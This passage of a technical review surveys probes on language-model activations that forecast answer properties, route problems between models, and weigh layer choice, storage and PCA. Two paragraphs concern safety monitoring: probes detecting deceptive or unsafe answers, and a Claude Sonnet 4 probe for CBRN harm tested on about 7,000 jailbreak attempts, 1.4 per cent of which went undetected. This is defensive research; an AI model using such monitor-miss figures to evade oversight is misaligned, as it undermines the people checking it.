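They discarded answers that revealed the property at the start, such as stories with an animal in the first two words. The probes predicted all six properties better than chance in four chat models and their base models. The probes still worked on a second dataset for each task, but less accurately. Length and number of steps were easiest to predict from the middle layers, and the animal and the chosen option from the late layers. The two correctness labels could be predicted about equally well from any layer after the first few.

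Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan their answers. They also asked the models to estimate the length of their answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual length. Most chat models did only slightly better, and still far worse than the probes.

Their baseline was random guessing, though, and a person who saw only the prompt could often beat it. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem will get a longer answer than a request for a capital city, and a complicated word problem takes more steps than a simple one. As with the choice of a tool, the activations may just be a good representation of the prompt. Calling this planning would require evidence that the activations reflect a choice the prompt leaves open.

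One test of this kind gave a negative result. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. Each question gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning to predict which option it would choose. On 155 wrong answers, the probe picked the correct option 70 per cent of the time and the model's choice 17 per cent of the time. The probe had learned to detect the correct answer, which is usually also the model's choice. As in the studies of hidden knowledge, the correct answer could be decoded even when the model then gave a different one.

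### Success rates and human difficulty

If a model samples its tokens at random, it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore estimated a success rate for each problem,

ŝ = (number of correct answers) / K

where K is the number of attempts. They used 50 attempts for the smaller Qwen models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with low, medium and high effort settings. The problems came from the AMC, a US mathematics competition for secondary-school students. A large number of students' results provided a second label for the same problems, their difficulty for humans.

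Linear probes on the last tokens of the prompt predicted both labels. The table gives the rank correlation between prediction and label, which is 1 if both rank the problems in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The text baseline is a linear model that uses only how often each word occurs in the problem, with more weight on rare words.

| Model | Human difficulty: probe | Human difficulty: text | Own success: probe | Own success: text |
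|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

A model's activations predict students' results better than the model's own, partly because the labels for the model's results are noisy. If the true success rate is 0.8, five attempts give an estimate with a standard error of 0.18, and even a perfect forecast would correlate imperfectly with such labels. But the gap is also large for the Qwen models, where 50 attempts reduce the standard error to 0.06, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Human difficulty is also easier to predict from a question's words alone, perhaps because topics such as probability are reliably hard for students.

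The probe beat the word counts by 0.15 to 0.19 when predicting the model's own success and by 0.09 to 0.15 when predicting human difficulty, so the activations add more when the label is specific to the model. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results also predicted its failures better than human difficulty ratings did, at every effort setting. The length of its solutions followed human difficulty instead, with longer solutions on problems that students find hard, even when the model solved them reliably.

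The results on coding were less favourable to the probes. A model counted as successful on a LiveCodeBench programming problem if at least one of five attempts worked. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, the word counts reached an AUROC of 0.83 and the linear probe 0.81. With a few hundred test problems, the standard error of such a score is nearly 0.03, so the two are effectively tied. For two Qwen2.5-Coder models without reasoning training, the probes scored 0.91 and 0.90, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the word counts.

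### Choosing a model for each problem

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their forecasts to decide which model should answer a problem. They had five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and GPT-OSS-20B at three effort settings. Each had its own probe. For a given problem, the router picked the option with the highest value of

p − λ · c

where p is the forecast chance of success, c the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has p = 0.80 and c = 0.1, and an expensive one has p = 0.95 and c = 1. With λ = 0.1 the expensive model wins, by 0.85 to 0.79. With λ = 0.2 the cheap one wins, by 0.78 to 0.75.

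On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, GPT-OSS-20B at high effort got 92.0 per cent right for $40.00. The router got 92.1 per cent right for $12.56, about 70 per cent less, even including the cost of the forecasts. On AIME 2025, a contest with 30 harder problems, it matched the best option for 35 to 37 per cent less. With perfect forecasts, it would have got 95.7 per cent right on MATH for $6.44, so better probes could still improve the router considerably.

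The 70 per cent saving is relative to the most expensive option. Always using GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort gets 91.4 per cent of problems right for $11.78, and the router gets 0.7 percentage points more for slightly more money. On GSM8K, always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B was as accurate as the router and cheaper. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried many values of λ and reported the results on the test problems, which makes the chosen trade-off look slightly better than a user could expect. A router that learns from embeddings of the question matched the high-effort accuracy on MATH but cost $38.60, because it sent 94 per cent of the problems to high effort. The researchers didn't test a router based on word counts, so it isn't clear how much of the saving requires activations.

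### Forecasting the activations of the answer

Each probe described so far predicts one label, so a new question about the answers requires a new probe. *Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) instead describes a system, called a metamodel, that forecasts a summary of the answer. Other probes can then read many properties from that summary.

They collected 500,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots and let Qwen3.5-9B answer each one four times with random sampling. For every answer, they averaged the activations of all its tokens at block 18, counting from 0. The metamodel's task was to predict the mean of these four vectors from the activations of the prompt at the same block. Their measure of success was the share of variation explained,

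R² = 1 − Σ ‖forecast − actual‖² / Σ ‖actual − overall average‖²

where both sums run over the test prompts. Always predicting the overall average would give 0, and perfect forecasts would give 1.

They chose block 18 because it gave the highest R² in a trial with 10,000 prompts (0.758, against 0.739 for block 17). The trial used each block's activations to predict that same block's answer activations, so the targets differed. A block could therefore score highest because its answer activations are unusually easy to predict, even if they don't contain the most useful information.

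A linear map from the last token of the prompt reached an R² of 0.78, and a neural network that used a learned mixture of the whole prompt reached 0.87. The linear map was better with few training prompts but soon stopped improving, while the network kept improving up to 500,000 prompts. Without further training, the network reached 0.73 on WeirdChat, a collection of prompts that provoke unexpected behaviour, and 0.68 on IFEval, a set of precise instructions about format. Eight answers per prompt gave most of the benefit of sixteen.

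He and Jiralerspong also forecast the spread, or how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. A request for a story leaves more room for variation than a request for a sum. One metamodel described the possible answer activations with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around the network's forecast. Another, called a flow, turned random noise into plausible answer activations. On the original kind of prompts, the predicted and observed spread had a rank correlation of 0.83 for the Gaussian and 0.69 for the flow. On average, the Gaussian overestimated the spread by 53 per cent and the flow by 30 per cent.

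Forecast activations retain some information about the answer's properties. He and Jiralerspong trained linear probes to recognise unwanted behaviour, such as deception or safety failures, in the activations of real answers, and then applied these probes to forecast activations. For comparison, they trained other probes to predict the behaviour directly from the prompt. The network's forecasts beat direct probing in all four groups of behaviour on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare behaviour, although some gains were small. On AUROC, at least one of the four forecasting methods beat direct probing in every group, but it was a different method each time, and choosing the best of four biases the comparison in favour of forecasting.

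The metamodel computes the forecast from the prompt's activations, so the forecast can't contain information that is absent from them. The gain probably comes from the training data. The direct probe was trained on 1,596 labelled prompts, while the metamodel was also trained on the answers to half a million prompts without behaviour labels. Forecasting is therefore most attractive for behaviour with few labelled examples.

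### What a reader of the text could infer

Anyone with a copy of the model can compute its activations from the text, so in that sense they are not private. Their practical value depends on whether they support better forecasts than another good reader of the same text could make.

He and Jiralerspong used the activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it read the prompt to forecast the answer activations of two newer models.

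| Answering model | Forecast from its own activations | Forecast from Qwen2.5-7B's activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.85 | 0.82 |

These R² values are for the neural network trained on 100,000 prompts. A different model that reads the same prompt can evidently provide most of what is predictable about an answer's average activation. Much of this is probably the answer's topic, language and format. A larger model than Qwen2.5-7B might close more of the gap. For Gemma 4, even forecasts from the model's own activations ranked prompts poorly by spread, with a rank correlation of 0.37 for the flow and about zero for the Gaussian.

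An average over the whole answer could hide small differences that decide whether the answer is right. Mrykhin and Malykh tested correctness directly and applied each model's detector to other models' answers as well as its own. Detectors generally did best on their own model's answers, but for a given set of answers, the detector from the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was typically the most accurate. The detectors were applied to finished answers, and a larger model's detector may do better simply because the model has learned more of the facts needed to check them.

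Kirin has the most thorough comparison between a probe and a model that reads only the text. It sampled four answers to each logic question and tested those that had not stated a conclusion after 48 tokens of reasoning. A linear probe on the activations over the prompt and those 48 tokens predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, while the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens reached only 0.515. DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller language model, reached 0.770 when trained to make the same prediction from the same text. Only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, so the difference of 0.012 is far too small to show that DeBERTa is better.

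The tie on this set depends on which answer is graded. The model sometimes states more than one final answer, and Kirin had graded the last. When Kirin graded the first instead, the probe scored 0.777 and DeBERTa 0.523. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, where Kirin graded the first answer from the start, the two were close again, at 0.683 for the probe and 0.701 for DeBERTa.

On the second set, Kirin also built a baseline from the token probabilities and six facts about the question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline scored 0.681, and adding the activations raised the score to 0.734. The 95 per cent interval for the increase ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the increase could be due to chance. One of the six facts was the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question, so the baseline is stronger than a practical one.

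Overall, text readers with plenty of labels from similar questions do better than probes in these comparisons. Activations help most on unfamiliar topics, as in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' tests, and on properties specific to one model, such as its success rate at maths. Even where a text reader is equally accurate, a probe takes less compute to run.

### Why sampling limits a forecast

If a model samples its tokens, the prompt determines only the chance of a correct answer. Suppose a model solves half of the questions 80 per cent of the time and the other half 20 per cent of the time, and a forecast separates the two halves perfectly. If each question gets one attempt, the easier half produces 80 per cent of the correct answers and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. A random correct answer therefore has a higher forecast score than a random wrong one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64,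 and the two tie with probability 0.32. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.80, and no forecast from the prompt could do better. If every question had a success rate of 50 per cent, the limit would be 0.5.

Taking a majority vote raises the limit. If each attempt is correct 80 per cent of the time and only one wrong answer is possible, the majority answer from five independent attempts is correct 94 per cent of the time, and the best possible AUROC in the example rises to 0.94. To remove the randomness entirely, Dong and colleagues and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose the most likely token at every step. Their probes therefore forecast only that answer, and a user who samples may get a different one. For sampled answers, Dong and colleagues suggest averaging the label over several attempts or predicting its whole distribution.

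### The effect of long reasoning

Even without randomness, a long answer is hard to forecast because most of the computation happens after the prompt. A 28-layer model that reasons for 10,000 tokens runs 280,000 layer steps after the activation the probe reads. During those steps it may make a mistake, detect it and switch to another method. A linear probe can't simulate this process and can use only the information in the activation it reads at the start.

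Lugoloobi and colleagues report that the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 as they raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to high. The probe predicts whether a majority vote among five answers will be correct. The figures average results from three datasets, excluding the AMC problems, and the AUROC changed very differently across the three.

| Dataset | Test problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
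|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Average of these three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

At high effort, the model solved 28 of the 30 AIME problems, so the score of 0.38 depends on where the probe ranked two failures. With AIME excluded, the average still falls at high effort, but only from 0.81 to 0.77. The nonlinear probe's apparent advantage at high effort, 0.76 against 0.64, also comes from ranking those two failures better. It did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

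The AMC results are better evidence that reasoning makes forecasts harder. They cover nearly 3,000 problems, and the score dropped at each step. The rank correlation with the success rate also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40, although noisy labels and the many problems the model always solved at high effort may explain part of that drop. The MATH results show that the loss isn't inevitable, but in a separate comparison on MATH, probes reached 0.84 and 0.85 for two versions of Qwen2.5-7B without long reasoning and only 0.74 for the DeepSeek version trained to reason at length.

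*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) probes the last layer of Qwen3-8B after the model has begun reasoning, to predict whether it will solve a problem. On 1,500 MATH problems, half of them easy and half hard, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. But the model solved 85 per cent of the easy problems and 32 per cent of the hard ones, so a forecast based only on which half a problem came from would reach about 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 within the easy problems and 0.72 within the hard ones. Four tokens contain hardly any reasoning, so most of this signal probably comes from the problem itself. David compared the probe with forecasts based on the length of the reasoning and the model's uncertainty about the next token, but not with one based on the problem's text.

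The probe's score fell for longer stretches of reasoning. David explains this as a selection effect, since only 566 of the 1,500 problems were still in progress after 512 tokens, and most of those were hard. The experiment also stopped every answer at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. Some answers labelled wrong may have been unfinished, and if so, the probe partly predicted length. Kirin ran into this problem on GSM8K. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61 per cent of answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448, 94 per cent of the responses that gave a readable answer were correct.

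Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question to separate how the reasoning went from how hard the question was. A forecast from the prompt alone gives both answers the same score. The probe that read the first 48 tokens of reasoning ranked the correct answer higher in 74 per cent of 73 such pairs from the second set. Word counts from the same text did about as well, at 75 per cent. In a larger group of 237 pairs, the incorrect answer usually reached its conclusion sooner. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in 76 per cent of the pairs where this happened and in 52 per cent of the rest, so it may have detected that the model was about to answer too quickly. On GSM8K, the probe ranked the correct answer higher in 53 per cent of pairs, which is compatible with guessing.

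## What it costs and gains to read one layer, several or all

Most of the probes described so far read a single layer. A probe that reads all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 times as many inputs. Running it still takes almost no compute, but storing the activations for training can take a lot of space, and a probe with more weights may need more labels.

### Storing, loading and running

Models usually compute activations at two bytes per number, so storing one layer's activations from Qwen2.5-7B takes 3,584 × 2 = 7,168 bytes per token, and storing all 28 layers' takes 200,704 bytes.

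| What is kept | One layer | All 28 layers |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 7 kB | 0.2 MB |
| Last token of 1,000 prompts | 7 MB | 0.2 GB |
| Last token of a million prompts | 7 GB | 200 GB |
| Every token of a million 500-token prompts | 3.6 TB | 100 TB |

With prompts of this length, storing all layers at the last token takes about one eighteenth of the space of storing one layer at every token. For a study with a thousand labelled prompts, all layers at the last token fit in 0.2 GB, so researchers don't need to pick a layer in advance to save space. Larger models take more space, such as Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192 and takes 1.3 MB per token for all layers.

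Averaging over tokens before saving also leaves only one vector per layer and prompt, but the researcher can't later try another way of weighting the tokens.

One can also store only the text and recompute the activations when needed. At four bytes per token, a million 500-token prompts take up 2 GB. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so Qwen2.5-7B needs about 15 billion operations per token. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would process all the prompts in a little over five hours.

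Loading stored activations takes time too. At 5 GB per second, one pass over the 3.6 TB from one layer takes 12 minutes, but a pass over the 100 TB from all 28 layers takes 5.6 hours, about as long as computing everything again. Training usually needs several passes. Storing activations for every token therefore makes sense for one layer, but much less for all of them. A researcher who recomputes the activations of one middle layer can also stop the model there, which saves about a third of the work at layer 19 of 28.

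Running the finished probe is cheap in either case. It takes about 7,000 operations per token for one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and 200,000 for all 28, which is roughly 0.001 per cent of what the model itself needs. The server doesn't even have to hold the joined vector in memory, because a linear probe's score is a sum over layers,

w · h = w₁ · h(1) + w₂ · h(2) + … + w₂₈ · h(28)

and each term can be added as soon as its layer has finished. Sun and colleagues measured the added time per task for their all-layer probes, including the time to extract the activations. It was 0.38 milliseconds for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.69 for Llama-3.3-70B, whose probe reads eleven times as many numbers. Processing the prompt typically takes 10 to 100 milliseconds.

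Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) similarly estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading all layers of Gemma 3 27B to detect harmful exchanges needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier. They assume that the 27B model has 46 layers and a width of 4,096, which appears to be a mistake. The released model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which raises the probe's total to about 667,000 operations. Gemma 3 4B still needs about 12,000 times as many.

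### What the other layers add

Sun and colleagues built a probe that reads all layers to predict whether a model needs a tool, and compared it with probes that read only the middle layer or only the last. They trained all three on activations at the last token of the prompt, using 900 labelled tasks. The table gives each probe's AUROC on 2,250 other tasks.

| Model | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer |
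|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

On every model, the all-layer probe scored 0.024 to 0.033 higher than the better of the two single layers. That is a sizeable gain when scores are already this high. For Llama-3.3-70B, it cut the chance of ranking a random pair of tasks in the wrong order from 8.8 to 6.4 per cent. The middle layer beat the last one on four of the six models.

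Giving a probe several layers together can help even when every layer contains the relevant information, because the probe can subtract one layer from another. Suppose one entry of the activation mostly reflects the topic. For a task that needs a tool, it is 5 at layer 10 and 6 at layer 20, because the layers in between have added 1. For a task on another topic that needs no tool, it is 7 at both layers. At layer 20 alone, the task that needs no tool has the higher value, but subtracting layer 10 from layer 20 gives 1 for the task that needs a tool and 0 for the other.

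The size of the gain is less certain, because the single-layer probes read only the exact middle and the end of each model. In the truth experiments by Wu and Wei, the best layer was at 64 to 80 per cent depth, so a better choice of layer might have reduced the gain.

Regularisation may also have favoured the all-layer probe. Sun and colleagues used the same strong penalty on large weights throughout the paper. It was close to the best value for all layers joined, but it is effectively much stronger for a single layer. If 29 layers were identical copies, a probe could divide each weight w evenly among them and make the same predictions, while the penalty fell from w² to 29 × (w/29)² = w²/29. Real layers are only similar, so the effect is smaller. But making the penalty ten times stronger lowered the all-layer probes' AUROC by 0.002 to 0.022, so the difference in effective penalty could account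 for part of their advantage. Tuning the penalty separately for each probe would show whether it does.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that more layers helped. Their probe read Claude Sonnet 4's activations to detect exchanges in which the model gave harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set the probe's threshold to flag 0.1 per cent of a collection of ordinary conversations, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges that people had written to get past the model's safeguards. About 1.4 per cent of these attempts succeeded undetected when the probe read all layers, and more did when it read fewer.

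This detector had plenty of training data, labelled by another model, and using more than about a quarter of the examples brought no improvement. The result therefore doesn't show that reading all layers is best when labels are scarce. Each missed case can also be serious in this task, so a small gain justifies more storage. For a less demanding task, reading every fourth layer of Qwen2.5-7B would reduce storage for a million prompts from 200 GB to 50 GB. Neighbouring layers are similar, so this may keep most of the benefit, but a researcher would have to test it on their own task.

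### How many labels a larger probe needs

Wu and Wei compared a one-layer probe with an all-layer probe on their truth dataset. The table gives the number of labels each probe needed for its error to fall halfway from chance level to its own lowest value.

| Qwen2.5 model | Weights, one layer | Labels, one layer | Weights, all layers | Labels, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 896 | 1,788 | 21,504 | 8,177 |
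| 1.5 billion | 1,536 | 395 | 43,008 | 2,036 |
| 3 billion | 2,048 | 127 | 73,728 | 975 |
| 7 billion | 3,584 | 99 | 100,352 | 2,132 |
| 14 billion | 5,120 | 65 | 245,760 | 846 |
| 32 billion | 5,120 | 63 | 327,680 | 1,356 |
| 72 billion | 8,192 | 15 | 655,360 | 243 |

For every model, the one-layer probe needed far fewer labels than the all-layer probe to perform well. With 32 labels, its AUROC was higher on all seven models, by as much as 0.28 on the largest. The all-layer probe first outperformed it at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the other four. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's AUROC was 0.08 higher on the smallest model but less than 0.005 higher on the two largest. A team with a large model and one good layer therefore has little to gain from reading the other layers on this task, however many labels it has.

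The number of labels at which an all-layer probe overtakes a one-layer probe depends on the task. Wu and Wei tested a rule that uses the one-layer probe below 10,000 labels and the all-layer probe above. Across their six datasets, the rule chose the better probe, or one nearly as good, in 68 per cent of the cases they sampled. Choosing with scaling laws fitted to smaller models of the same family did so in 82 per cent. For Qwen2.5-32B on truth, the laws predicted a crossover at 9,300 labels, and the measured value was 9,100.

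These results seem to conflict with those of Sun and colleagues, whose all-layer probe performed best with only 900 labels. But the two probes Wu and Wei compared differ in more than the number of layers. The one-layer probe reads only the last token, while the all-layer probe scores every token, smooths the scores and takes the highest. They are also trained differently. With few labels, a probe that reads many tokens may not have learned which ones matter.

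Another experiment by Wu and Wei supports this explanation. Using a single layer, they compared a last-token probe with one that learned how much weight to give each of the last 64 positions. With 100 labels, the last token alone was better by 0.028 to 0.065. With 10,000 labels, the learned weights were better by 0.025 to 0.046. The same reversal therefore occurs with only one layer, and some of the all-layer probe's lead with many labels probably comes from reading more tokens. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network on the same vector made almost no difference on average, even with a million labels.

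The number of weights is also a poor guide to how many labels a probe needs. In the table, the all-layer probe for the largest model has 30 times as many weights as the one for the smallest, but it reaches the halfway point with about 3 per cent of the labels. For logistic regression, the mathematics helps to explain this. At the minimum of the training objective given in the first section, the derivative is zero, so

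w = (1 / 2λN) Σ (y − p) h

The probe's weight vector is a weighted sum of the training activations, so fitting it to 900 examples means choosing 900 coefficients, whether each activation has 3,584 entries or 663,552. The penalty λ limits how closely the probe can follow individual examples.

In Sun and colleagues' study, all-layer probes trained on 90 tasks had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89, and with 450 tasks they came within 0.02 of their final scores. It is therefore reasonable to try all layers at the last token, with a strong penalty, when there are a few hundred labels. It is better to have thousands of labels before reading every token as well.

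### Choosing one layer

A researcher can compare layers on a validation set without storing every layer for the whole dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B, they could save all layers at the last token for 10,000 prompts, which takes 2 GB, choose a layer, and then save only that layer for the full million, which takes 7 GB more. Testing a few depths is often enough, since neighbouring layers tend to score about the same. Wu and Wei used layers at 40, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent of the model's depth for most models in their main experiments. Using a fixed depth, such as 60 per cent, avoids the comparison but can be a poor choice for a particular task.

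In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose the layer without labels. Their method computes the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each layer and picks the first peak that isn't followed by a steady climb to a higher value within the next few layers (seven in the main experiments). They believe the first peak reflects abstract meaning, while a later and often higher peak near the output reflects the return of details about wording. This fits an earlier finding by Cheng, Doimo and colleagues that probes for meaning are most accurate around a peak in intrinsic dimension.

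To test the method, they trained small neural networks to detect wrong answers to questions and unfaithful summaries, using the last token the model had written. They compared several rules for choosing the layer. The table gives the average AUROC over five sets of questions and two sets of summaries.

| Model and task | Lowest validation loss | Highest intrinsic dimension | First effective peak |
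|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions | 0.725 | 0.684 | 0.725 |
| Mistral 7B, questions | 0.846 | 0.807 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, summaries | 0.591 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| Mistral 7B, summaries | 0.712 | 0.734 | 0.771 |

On questions, the new rule was barely better than choosing layers by validation loss, and on TriviaQA with Llama it was worse, with an AUROC of 0.752 against 0.786. On summaries it was clearly better for Mistral, which is odd because the rule uses no labels and validation loss does. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues chose by validation loss but measured success by AUROC. A probe that ranks examples well can still have a high loss if its probabilities are too extreme, so choosing by validation AUROC would have been a fairer comparison. Wang and colleagues also developed the rule after looking at how intrinsic dimension changes across layers in their experiments,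 which may have helped it on the same models and datasets. It did well on three other Llama models too, though it wasn't always the best there.

The method saves little in practice. It took about 10 seconds for all 32 layers of Llama, compared with 30 seconds for the validation sweep. It still needs activations from every layer, and the probe still needs labels. It would be most useful when labels are so few that setting some aside for validation would noticeably weaken the probe, or when validation scores are too noisy to distinguish between layers.

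The choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer, and it requires no extra storage. Llama often kept writing after answering, repeating itself or changing the subject until it reached the length limit. Wang and colleagues therefore also read the activation at the end of the first sentence. On average, this improved every detection method they tested, and it helped much more with Llama than with Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence.

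### Mixing layers

A learned weighted sum, like the one Tenney, Das and Pavlick used on BERT, combines all layers into a vector the size of a single layer's. For Qwen2.5-7B, it adds only 28 layer weights to a one-layer probe. Training still requires the activations of all layers, so the sum saves no storage until the weights are fixed. If the weights have to be positive, the sum can't subtract one layer from another, as a probe on all the layers concatenated can.

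Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026), in *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, compared such a sum with more elaborate methods. They averaged the token vectors at each layer and used the averages in five text classification tasks, including identifying banking customers' intents and the emotion in a message. Their own methods treat each layer as a node in a graph. Each node sends a learned message to its neighbours and updates its vector with those it receives, and the network then pools the nodes into one vector. In one version, every layer exchanges messages with every other. In the Cayley version, each layer has only four neighbours, arranged so that any two layers are within a few steps of each other. A simpler network, Deepset, pools the layers without exchanging messages. The table gives the average accuracy over the five tasks, in per cent.

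| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 57.0 | 54.7 | 60.3 |
| Best single layer | 60.5 | 61.8 | 64.9 |
| Learned weighted sum | 54.2 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Neural network on the last layer | 74.7 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Deepset | 79.1 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Graph, all layers connected | 87.2 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
| Graph, Cayley version | 85.5 | 88.2 | 88.2 |

The weighted sum did worse than the best single layer on every task, including with a fourth model, Qwen3-8B. The sum could have matched that layer by giving it all the weight, so the problem must lie partly in how the weights were learned. Differences in scale may also have hurt the sum, since layers with long vectors dominate it. This is one set of experiments, but it gives little reason to prefer a weighted sum to picking a single layer with a validation sweep.

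The graph networks did much better, although most of their advantage over the plain last layer doesn't come from combining layers. On Llama 3 8B, the Cayley version gained 28 points over the last layer, but a neural network that read only the last layer gained 24, so the remaining 4 points are a better estimate of what the other layers contributed. On Pythia-410M, the same estimate is 11 points, so smaller models may benefit more. The arrangement of the graph seems less important. The fully connected version averaged higher than the Cayley version on two of the three models, and Deepset was about as good as both on Gemma.

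Ulanovski and colleagues didn't include a neural network on the best single layer, which might have closed more of the gap. They also didn't include a regularised linear probe on the joined activations of all layers, like the one in the tool-call study. The linear probe is the natural one to try first. It needs the activations of every layer, as the graph network does, but for a model with 8 billion parameters it adds only about 100,000 to 150,000 weights, while the graph network can add up to 8 million.

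## Reducing activations with principal component analysis

A researcher can shorten the activation vectors instead of choosing among layers. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces each vector with its coordinates along the few directions in which the activations vary most. For one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, it might reduce 3,584 numbers to 64. PCA finds these directions without using the labels, so it helps a probe only if the coordinates it keeps contain information about the property of interest.

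### The procedure

Take the last-token activations h₁ to h_N of N training prompts, each with d entries.

1. Centre the activations by subtracting their average μ from each one. Some researchers also standardise them by dividing each entry by its standard deviation across the prompts.
2. Find the directions of greatest variance. The covariance matrix is C = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ − μ)(hᵢ − μ)ᵀ, and the variance along a direction a of length 1 is aᵀCa. The first principal component is the direction with the largest variance. The second has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and their variances s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … are its eigenvalues.
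3. Make the first k directions the rows of a matrix W and compute z = W(h − μ), which has k entries.
4. Fit the probe on z instead of h. For a new prompt, use the same μ and W.

The explained variance is (s₁ + … + s_k) / (s₁ + … + s_d).

Suppose four activations have two entries each: (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). The first component is the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 4.5, and the second is (1, −1)/√2, with a variance of 0.5. Keeping only the first component retains 90 per cent of the variance and reduces the four activations to 2.12, 2.12, −2.12 and −2.12. A probe can still separate the first two activations from the last two, but not the first from the second.

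Going from 3,584 numbers to 64 makes each vector 56 times smaller, or 128 bytes instead of 7,168. A linear probe doesn't need W once training is over. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, write out the conversion:

w · z + b = (Wᵀw) · h + b − (Wᵀw) · μ

A linear probe on the k retained components is equivalent to a linear probe on the full activation whose weight vector lies in the span of those k directions. PCA saves space and time in training the probe, and it speeds up methods that compare each new activation with many stored ones, but it doesn't make the probe faster to run.

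The main reason to shorten the vectors is that, with few labels, an unpenalised probe on thousands of entries can fit even random labels perfectly. If N activations lie in general position in d dimensions, a linear probe can separate them perfectly for every labelling when N is at most d + 1, and for half of all labellings when N is 2(d + 1). With 3,584 entries, these values of N are 3,585 and 7,170 prompts. With 64 components, they are 65 and 130, so a probe has practically no chance of fitting 900 random labels perfectly.

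### When the largest variation is irrelevant

Suppose equal numbers of examples are labelled "yes" and "no", and each activation has two entries. The first entry has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to the label. The second is +1 for "yes" examples and −1 for "no" examples, so its variance is 1. The entries are uncorrelated, so the principal components are the entries themselves. The first component explains 100/101, or 99 per cent, of the variance, but a probe that uses only this component has an AUROC of 0.5. The second component explains 1 per cent of the variance but separates the labels perfectly.

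Real activations can come close to this. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, the last word of a statement sometimes dominated the variation, so keeping only the first few components could have lost much of the difference between true and false statements.

Standardising helps in the two-entry example. Both entries then have a variance of 1, and any chance correlation between them makes the first component an equal mixture of the two. If the first entry follows a bell curve, this mixture has an AUROC of 0.92. But standardising works here because the irrelevant variation is in a single entry. If it affects hundreds of entries, they remain correlated after standardising, and the irrelevant direction can still have the largest variance.

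### A theory of how many components to keep

*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé et al., 2026) works out the best number of components for an idealised case. PCA finds the components from nᵤ unlabelled vectors. A regression then learns to predict a vector's label from its first k components, using n separate labelled vectors. The vectors have d entries, with variance s in one strong direction and variance 1 in all the others. The label is a weighted sum of the entries plus noise. In the main analysis, the regression has no penalty, and when several weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, it picks the shortest.

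They derived an exact formula for the error when all these numbers are large. It has three main parts:

- **Missing signal** is the part of the true weight vector that the regression can't recover, either because PCA dropped it or because there are fewer labels than components.
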